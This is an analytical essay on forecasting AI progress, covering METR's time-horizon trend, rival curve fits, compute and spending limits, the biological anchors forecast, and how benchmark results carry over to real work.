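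Opus 4.6 also exceeded the seven-month exponential. Starting from one hour in March 2025, that line reaches only about five hours by July 2026, and the two-part forecast of Ge and colleagues stays close to it until then. Both forecasts were too low by February 2026. The result therefore refutes a ceiling of three or four hours and counts against the old slope, but an S-curve with a much higher ceiling remains possible.

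### How long should a trend last?

Alexander argues that anyone who expects a plateau should either model the causes, such as the growth of data centres, or explain why a simple default doesn't apply. That default, known as Lindy's law, is that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander illustrates it with a geyser and a sign giving the time since its last eruption. An eruption within the hour is likely if the sign reads ten minutes, but unlikely if it reads 100,000 years, because the visitor would have had to arrive in the last hour of a cycle at least that long.

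The mathematics depends on one assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If T is the trend's age, the chance that it lasts at least x more years is then

P = T/(T + x).

The AI trend, counted from 2019, was about seven years old when Alexander wrote. It had a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years, and so a 22% chance of ending sooner. The median remaining life equals the trend's age, because P is one half when x equals T.

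This formula describes a Pareto distribution, a family in which very long lives are fairly common, with its exponent set to 1. Alexander admits not knowing what that assumption means for AI, and the answer depends heavily on it. For any exponent a, the chance of surviving is (T/(T + x))^a. If a is 2, the chance of an end within two years rises to 40%. Alexander's own wording gives some support for that value, because he first states the rule in terms of the *average* remaining life. For a Pareto distribution, that average equals the age only when a is 2, and it is infinite when a is 1.

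The choice of when a trend began and what counts as its end matters as much as the exponent. Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed, and METR's trend seems to have changed in early 2024. For a trend less than three years old in late 2026, the same formula with an exponent of 1 gives a little over a 40% chance that it will end within two years. A trend can also end because progress gets faster, as the seven-month trend did after about five years.

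The random-moment assumption is also doubtful, because people take an interest in a trend when it is doing something remarkable. The rule shouldn't be used when better information is available, as with a 90-year-old man, to whom it would give an even chance of reaching 180. For AI, forecasters know a good deal about chips and spending but much less about where new training methods will come from, so the rule works best as a check on overconfidence. A forecaster who is 90% sure of a plateau within two years needs specific evidence to justify going so far above the rule's estimate of something like 22% or 40%.

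### Four shapes, one record

Moss compared the curves more fairly by fitting them all to the same task results with the same method. Like the ECI, the analysis uses item response theory, but it also assumes that ability follows one of four paths over time. A straight line in ability makes the horizon grow exponentially. A quadratic and a power law both allow the growth to speed up. The fourth path is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

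All four fitted equally well. Moss scored them on how well they would predict each result if it were left out, and the scores differed by at most about six points, with almost identical calibration. The forecasts were another matter:

| Path of ability | Mean date for a one-month horizon | 95% range | Mean date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
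| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | – | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic reach the one-month threshold ten months apart and the 125-year threshold 31 months apart. Moss connects the latter threshold with the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding. Each range assumes that its curve is right, so a forecaster who reports only one row leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

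Kwa objected that Moss had used only the newer data, and that some of these curves would fit the earlier models, back to GPT-2, badly. Moss added those models and found that the scores were still within about three points of one another, though a visible kink in the record made every smooth curve harder to fit. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date stayed close to Moss's starting assumption, which means that the data contained almost no information about it.

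Leaving out one result at a time is an easy test, because filling in a missing result is easier than predicting a future model's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a harder one. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early part of a record, measured how far each curve's predictions were from the results of models in the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. They did this for METR's horizon, the ECI and two other indices, one built from mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

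On the first three measures, a single straight line did worse than curves that speed up. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves were nearly as good on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The results are evidence of a speed-up before 2026, but they don't test the plateau hypothesis because none of the eight curves had a ceiling.

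### Which years to fit

The kink matters more to most forecasts than the choice between smooth curves. METR's 196-day doubling time for the whole record has an interval of 162 to 223 days on the original tasks, and its 131-day doubling time for models since 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days on the newer tasks. The intervals do not quite overlap, which suggests that the trend did change, but the two estimates share many models and use partly different tasks.

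Anyone can make a trend look faster by starting the line just before a run of good results. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests for this by comparing one straight line with two joined segments, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The two segments scored better. The analyst then refitted the curves thousands of times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the AI models. The median date for the join was late April 2024, and half the dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but 5% fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

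Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the faster trend, but an April 2024 start doesn't fit it well, since o1-preview came out five months later and several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster line. When the analyst fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, reasoning looked like a good explanation. Readers of the post suggested that developers may have started using reinforcement learning on automatically checkable problems, the training behind reasoning models, somewhat before they released any. The date where the fitted lines meet isn't enough to choose between these accounts, because it can be off by months and too many things changed in AI in 2024.

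A change in the tasks could also look like a change in progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty stays flat from two to 30 minutes. Leading models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons could have risen quickly there without much gain in ability. But METR's published horizons still track ability almost exactly, so the flat stretch hardly affects the published slope. The fast growth also continued beyond that range. On METR's newer tasks, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

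The best evidence that the trend has really changed would be a speed-up that appears only where its supposed cause was at work. WeirdML comes close to providing this. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting, and Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a modest speed-up. If the pattern is real, the faster trend applies only to work that a program can mark, mostly code and mathematics.

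A faster trend can also end. *METR Time Horizons*, another forum analysis, from early 2026, estimated the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and predicted a return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of the computing budget that developers could no longer expand it quickly. One reader pointed out that 80% horizons already seemed to have returned to the old slope after OpenAI's o3. The slowdown hasn't yet appeared in the headline doubling time, which Kinniment and colleagues put at 3.6 months in November 2026. Even a temporary speed-up has a lasting effect, since two years at 3.5 months per doubling leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at seven months would.

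The 3.6-month doubling time is also evidence about whether growth is still accelerating. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time for models since 2024 at 89 days. If growth had kept accelerating, the doubling time should have been shorter by the end of the year, but 3.6 months is about 110 days. This favours a single change of pace over continuous acceleration, but only mildly, because METR changed its tasks between the two figures.

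Extending the three January slopes from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to late November 2026 gives about 19 hours with the slope since 2019, 37 with the slope since 2023, and 92 with the slope since 2024. Public models reached up to 27 hours, between the first two projections. That implies a doubling time of about five months over the year, but the new tasks were harder, so some of the growth may be hidden. To tell whether progress slowed or the new tasks only made it look slower, METR would need to run the same models on both sets of tasks and report both results.

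In late 2026, a forecaster could be quite near a plateau without being able to see it. Suppose the ceiling is 167 hours, one working month, and the doubling time was initially 3.6 months. When the horizon reaches 27 hours, 16% of the ceiling, the doubling time has lengthened only to 4.3 months, a change much smaller than the disagreements between the estimates above. The doubling time doesn't reach 7.2 months, twice its initial value, until the horizon is about 84 hours.

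## Whether the causes of the trend will continue

METR's chart has release dates on its horizontal axis, but AI models improve because developers buy more chips, gather more data, run more experiments and find better training methods, all of which cost money. The date can stand in for these inputs while they grow at steady rates. If one of them changes pace, the trend line can bend without any sign of it in the earlier points.

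Trends in the inputs can break too. Amodei and Hernandez estimated that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. Epoch AI later found this rate too high and saw signs that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published the estimate. In 2024, Sevilla and Roldán, also writing for Epoch AI, estimated growth of four to five times a year. Anyone who extended the faster rate for five years would have overestimated compute about a hundredfold.

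### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a regular relation between what goes into a model and how well it performs. The best-known ones concern loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. They are power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor:

L = L₀ + k × C^(−a).

L is the loss, C is training compute, and L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. If a is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains of that part by another 11%. Halving the removable part takes about a million times the compute. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, which is why developers have been willing to pay for very large training runs before seeing the results.

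The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the law doesn't predict which mistakes will disappear. A small fall in the loss might come from better punctuation or better arithmetic. Abilities can also appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. If a task has 50 independent steps and all of them must succeed, a model that fails 5% of steps completes the task 8% of the time. At a 1% failure rate, the model completes it 61% of the time, and at 0.1%, 95%. Forecasting abilities from compute therefore also requires a relation between compute and performance on tasks.

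### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, proposed such a relation for METR's measure. Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon H depend on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A:

H = F(A × C).

If A doubles, a developer gets the same result from half the compute. F can be any smooth function at this stage. The second equation, borrowed from the economics of research, describes how algorithms improve:

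dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute that developers use for experiments, λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Human researchers don't appear in the equation. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck, which they note rules out a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own research.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, E^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithms grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. (All growth rates here are rates of change in the logarithm.) If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the research budget, both grow at the same rate g as the total, and

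growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Since λ and β are constants, γ must have been constant too, which means F was a power law over that period. If it remains one, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the horizon.

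To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose in roughly a straight line. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after also correcting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. But most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues call the result consistent with the theory but not decisive.

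Their estimate of γ is 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold and the horizon 3.3-fold, which is one doubling every seven months. The 3.5-fold figure comes from solving the same equation for algorithmic progress, so arriving at seven months doesn't test the model. The figure matches an earlier independent estimate, but its own confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year.

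### What a slowdown would cost

Whitfill and colleagues based their estimates of future compute on OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which run to 2030. In those forecasts, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. This slowdown delays their model's date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. The delay at 80% success is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is further behind when the slowdown begins. The slowdown adds the same number of months to each remaining doubling, so the total delay is proportional to the number left. The 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by a little over two doublings. Since those extra doublings add about three years of delay, horizon growth in this scenario must fall to roughly a third of its old rate.

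When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening at the top of their data, the estimated delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The forecast also assumes that chip performance per dollar will keep improving at its historical rate. Benjamin Todd has objected that chipmakers' research budgets depend on chip sales, so if spending stopped growing, those improvements would fade too.

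But the forecast starts from a trend that had already changed. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow tenfold a year. With γ at 0.454, this requires effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year. If compute itself grows fourfold, algorithms have to improve 40-fold instead of 3.5-fold. Either algorithmic progress has become much faster or the horizon now responds differently to compute. Both possibilities undermine the claim that the old ratio between horizon growth and compute growth will hold.

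The assumption that AI doesn't speed up AI research has also become harder to defend. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model and find that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. They also give labour about two-thirds of the weight in research at OpenAI, so the link between compute and horizon growth would weaken considerably if AI could do much of that labour.

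The faster trend greatly reduces the projected delay. Suppose a model with a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 has an 80% horizon one-fifth as long, or 5.4 hours. A one-month horizon at 80% success is then five doublings away, and at 3.6 months per doubling it would arrive in May 2028. If growth slows to a third of that rate from the start of 2028, the date moves to February 2029, a delay of nine months instead of seven years. A compute slowdown matters most for milestones that are still several doublings away when it begins. For example, it would delay a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) by about three years.

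In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt extrapolated a 170-day doubling time and estimated that AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in four years, and expected compute growth to start slowing at about the same time. The nine-month estimate depends on the faster trend lasting through 2027, which is doubtful if that trend's main cause was a gain that developers can make only once.

### Gains that come only once

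Reinforcement learning was a small part of training budgets when developers began using it to build reasoning models, so they could multiply it many times over while adding little to the total. For example, if 99 units of a 100-unit budget go to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and one goes to reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total to only 109 units.

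| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99 | 1 | 100 | – |
| After one tenfold increase | 99 | 10 | 109 | 9% |
| After two | 99 | 100 | 199 | 83% |
| After three | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 452% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds almost nothing to the total budget, and the second doubles it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. If capabilities improved quickly in 2024 and 2025 because developers were moving through the first rows of this table, progress should slow when they reach the last one. *METR Time Horizons* uses this argument to predict a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. In early 2026, it expressed doubt that reinforcement learning could keep growing so fast for much more than another year.

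There is some evidence that developers shifted their effort this way. ryan_greenblatt thought GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model, which suggests OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining. The speed-up Epoch AI found is also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

The usual reply is that new methods have kept replacing exhausted ones. Reinforcement learning, for example, sped up progress when the returns to pretraining seemed to be weakening. *METR Time Horizons* concedes that companies can find methods that raise capabilities for a small fraction of their compute, and names better tools and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, as possible successors. A critic who considers only current methods will tend to underestimate progress, because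 nobody can yet list their replacements.

However, even if a successor always arrives, it may arrive late, and AI research has had long periods of disappointment before. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, counts only two clear bends in the history of AI trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. Smaller inventions helped keep the trend lines straight in between, but boosts as large as the one from reinforcement learning seem rare.

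So far the slowdown hasn't shown up in METR's headline doubling time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) revises its forecast for progress in 2026 from a bit slower than 2025 to clearly faster, partly because more useful AI speeds up AI research. The budget arithmetic still holds, but using it to estimate when the slowdown starts requires knowing how much developers now spend on reinforcement learning, which they rarely publish.

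### Money and local opposition

Compute growth depends on a few companies' willingness to keep raising their spending. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Their combined total is up to $740 billion. In 2025 they spent about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026).

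This is growth of about 1.8 times in a year. For training compute to grow fourfold in that year, cheaper computing and a larger share of spending on training would have to supply the remaining factor of 2.2. The comparison is rough, because the companies also build for customers and for other services. But spending can't keep growing this fast for long. Four more years at this rate would bring the four companies' spending to nearly $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current annual US GDP. *METR Time Horizons* also forecasts that compute growth will slow after 2030, because further scaling would cost trillions of dollars.

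AI spending is already straining company finances. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that construction had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. The $3 trillion in the title is Bloomberg's count of future commitments by five companies, and it includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Investors have become nervous too, and an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026).

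In a reply to readers of the review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guessed that a collapse in investment would delay progress by only a year or two, but admitted not having thought about the question much. Alexander reasoned that Google would survive, hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply, and that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would accept lower profits before it stopped selling. One reader replied that nobody would build new chip factories, so the amount of compute added each year would stop growing. If so, total compute would still rise, but by a smaller percentage each year, and horizon growth depends on that percentage in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Alexander's guess is plausible for a near milestone but too optimistic for a distant one.

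Local opposition is a separate obstacle, because even a company with enough money needs somewhere to build. US voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, November 2026).

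The number of ballot measures isn't enough to estimate how much computing capacity the votes will block, but they are more likely to delay projects than to stop them, because companies can move to other towns or countries. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Edelman and Ho that compute growth will slow because ever larger projects take longer to complete. Searching for willing towns would add to that time. Together, these obstacles make it unlikely that compute will keep growing fourfold a year into the 2030s, though none of them puts an upper limit on AI capability.

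### The biological anchors forecast

The best-known attempt to forecast AI from its inputs is Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

That question has two halves. The first is how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated the compute that had gone into it. Since there are several ways to count this, the report combines six estimates, the anchors. As Epoch AI summarises them:

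| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
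| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. "Horizon" here means roughly how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change has made it better or worse, which differs from METR's use of the term. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* compares a slot machine, which pays out within a second, with founding a company, where the result may take ten years. Training requirements rise in proportion to the horizon, to about H × 10³⁰ operations for a horizon of H seconds.

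The second half of the forecast is an estimate of when someone could afford that much compute. Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, the two halves gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050, with a median of 2052.

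Alexander's review finds that Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were close to what happened. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year, while later measurements showed about 200%. Because of this and some smaller underestimates, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

In a simplified calculation, the higher growth rate makes the forecast ten years earlier. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so a threshold of 10³⁵ was 12 orders of magnitude away. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach it in 22 years, in 2042, while growth of 10.7-fold would reach it in 12 years, in 2032. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 13 years, so that parameter accounts for most of the difference. Cotra's median was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth to slow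 after 2025.

The low figure came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image classifiers. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than they would on general intelligence. Later research found the reverse, that progress can look ten times slower on an easy task than on a hard one, because researchers have already found most of the improvements for the easy task.

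Cotra acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the component her report had examined least. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, an early critique, noted that most of the work had gone into estimating the compute requirement, with a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, and little into the trends. Nostalgebraist argued that a model with many parts can still depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the report used single values for uncertain growth rates, which made its range of dates too narrow. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

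A reader of Alexander's review suspected that social pressure had influenced the result, because a date in the 2050s sounded respectable in 2020. The reader pointed out that Cotra made about five revisions to the model when shortening the forecast in 2022, and that none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander answered that Cotra had little other research to draw on, and that even rounding up the image-classifier figure would have left the date far too late. Other forecasters were also cautious about the inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that a group of forecasters with strong track records did worse than Cotra on the price of compute, where the later estimate fell outside their 90% interval.

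Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he expected some new kind of AI to make the brain comparisons irrelevant. Alexander concludes that no such shift has happened, although Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. The review also treats the anchors as roughly correct, but this is premature because nobody can check a threshold before an AI has crossed it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a reason, from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph, to doubt Cotra's estimate that algorithms in 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. The estimate rested largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet at a threefold improvement a year, algorithms gain more than nine orders of magnitude in 20 years. Each order of magnitude of error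 in the threshold moves the forecast date by nearly two years at the growth rate Cotra expected, and by about one year at the rate that followed.

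## From test tasks to real work

Even if developers keep finding the money, chips and methods to sustain METR's trend, it will show only that models can complete increasingly long test tasks. A forecaster who wants to know when a company can hand over its software projects to AI also has to assume that success on the test carries over to real work. That depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is taken to measure. A written driving exam, for example, has high construct validity as a test of traffic rules but much lower validity as a test of driving.

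On METR's tasks, human working time predicts fairly consistently how hard a task is for AI, but this relation doesn't hold everywhere. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa gives the example of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance software jobs. A job's price should roughly follow the hours of work involved, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing diagnostic plots with every set of horizons so that readers can check whether the relation holds.

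### Why benchmarks favour tidy tasks

Benchmark designers have to run each task many times on many models at a reasonable cost, so they prefer self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can grade. Such tasks are also fairer to people and agents who are new to the project. Most real work, however, depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code.

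In the original METR paper, Kwa and colleagues listed five ways in which their tasks differ from real ones. A program marks every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. No task involves working or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, few carry a penalty for a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Repairing a live payment system may differ from these tasks in all five ways.

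Kwa and colleagues also rated the tasks that take a person a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors. No model of the time passed more than 30% of the messier half. Success rates rose at a similar pace on both halves, though even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

A task that a program can mark is also easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Kwa points out that to keep automatically marked tasks from overstating real performance, a benchmark designer would have to build more realistic environments than the ones AI companies build for training. Scores can therefore rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure, even if nobody trains on the test itself.

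SWE-bench Verified, which grades bug fixes by running the project's tests, shows how large the difference can be. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed. On that basis, a model that scores 70% produces acceptable fixes for about 35% of the bugs. METR adds that more feedback or better prompting could narrow the gap. Human programmers also revise their code after a reviewer objects.

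### Witkin's case against the chart

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer that METR's chart supports no meaningful conclusions. Witkin's main complaints are that the tasks are unrealistic, that models may have seen some of the answers, and that the figures for how long the tasks take humans are unsound.

Of METR's original 170 tasks, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families on the chart to METR's own list of contamination risks. Eleven had public solutions, and ten more had public tasks but no public solutions. If models had memorised answers, their success would be weak evidence of ability. When METR later left out the tasks it had made public, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole trend.

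The complaint about human times is stronger. METR recruited its HCAST testers mainly through its employees' professional networks. The chart used 286 successful attempts at the 97 tasks, about three per task. METR paid by the hour, so slower work earned more. It also paid bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. The testers also lacked background knowledge. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintain it were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers.

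An employer needs to compare AI with the person who would otherwise do the job. If a task takes a hired tester five hours but the usual engineer one, a model that completes it saves the employer one hour of work. METR accepts this and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

The standard defence is that an error shared by all tasks moves the trend line without changing its slope. Overestimating task times by a factor of 5 to 18 amounts to 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which would delay a forecast date by eight to 15 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Witkin replies that the error isn't the same for all tasks, because expertise probably saves little time on very short tasks and a lot on long ones. Suppose the listed time is right for a one-minute task, but an expert needs only 48 minutes for a task listed at eight hours. The two tasks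 are then 5.6 doublings apart instead of 8.9, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 11 months.

Some of Witkin's own evidence implies that METR's chart understates growth. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the measured times of short tasks more than those of long ones. Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in human times, but ErnestScribbler included it and the doubling time hardly changed. Witkin has shown that the hours on the axis are an unreliable measure of what an expert's time is worth. The claim that the chart contains no signal is much harder to support, because horizons grow exponentially even in the example with compressed times.

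### Common misreadings

Kwa wrote the January note because readers, including supporters of the chart, were drawing conclusions that the evidence didn't support. A common mistake is to read the horizon as the time a model can work alone instead of the amount of human labour it can replace.

Another mistake is to apply a software horizon to other kinds of work. When METR used the same method in other fields, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where a model operates programs by looking at the screen. Poor perception was one cause. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

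A 40- to 100-fold difference is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons for computer use double every 3.6 months, as they do for software, they trail software by 19 to 24 months. METR found similar exponential trends across several domains, which supports treating the difference as a lag. But those trends also come from benchmarks, so they can't show that AI improves as fast on messier work in the same domains.

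Nor does a horizon allow a manager to delegate every shorter task. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, checking the AI's result takes c hours, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failure, delegation costs on average

c + (1 − p) × T

hours of human time, so it saves time only when c is less than p × T. At a 50% success rate, delegating a four-hour task is worthwhile if checking takes under two hours. At 90%, it still saves nothing if the only way to check the result is to do the task again. The formula also leaves out the harm from failures that pass the check. Kwa estimates that some tasks need success rates above 98% before automating them makes sense, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

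Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double automation. An AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take longer. For very long tasks, even the meaning of a horizon is unclear. Most projects that take months require collaboration, but METR's tasks have no back-and-forth with a person. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do a whole three-year project alone, and METR's method doesn't measure which.

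### Reliability over many steps

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds on repeated tries and on close variants of a task. Critics of AI agents often point out that small failure rates add up. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability q, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing it is qⁿ.

| Success per step | All of 20 steps | All of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
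| 97% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets 97% of steps right will fail almost half of all 20-step tasks. But the same arithmetic gives a reason to expect fast progress. At 97% per step, the agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 23 steps. If the failure rate falls from 3% to 0.3%, that number rises tenfold to about 230, although the success rate per step has risen by less than three percentage points.

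The formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If it notices and repairs half of its failures, the effective success rate per step rises from 97% to 98.5%, and it completes 74% of 20-step tasks. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes 94%. Programming mistakes are fairly easy to notice and repair, because faulty code often produces an error message. The uncorrected figure is more realistic when mistakes stay hidden or can't be undone, as when an agent sends confidential files to the wrong customer. Since METR's tasks rarely penalize single mistakes, they probably give agents more chances to recover than much real work does.

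The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but they tend to cluster. An agent could average 97% per step by completing all 20 steps in 97 projects out of 100 and none in the other three, in which case it would complete 97% of projects. METR's data allow a rough test. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time, its chance of completing a task of length t would be

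p = 2^(−t/h),

where h is its 50% horizon. With a one-hour horizon, it would complete an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time, while METR's fitted curve gives about 14%. For a twelve-minute task, the formula gives 87% and METR's curve 80%. The simple model is thus far too pessimistic about long tasks and slightly too optimistic about short ones. Some long tasks happen to suit the agent, and some short ones contain an obstacle that it can't get past.

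Retries also help less when successes and failures cluster by task. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each independent try, three tries would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But the tasks near GPT-5's horizon split about evenly into those it always passed, those it always failed and those with mixed results. If it passes the mixed ones half the time, three tries would produce at least one success on only 62.5% of all these tasks. Someone would also have to recognise which attempt succeeded.

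Nobody has measured how long a task can be before an AI's success rate drops below 99%. Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR expects horizons at such high reliability to follow a trend similar to those of the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends have been similar to each other.

### Developers and AI researchers at work

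In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, an online summary of METR's research, also reports the 19% slowdown.

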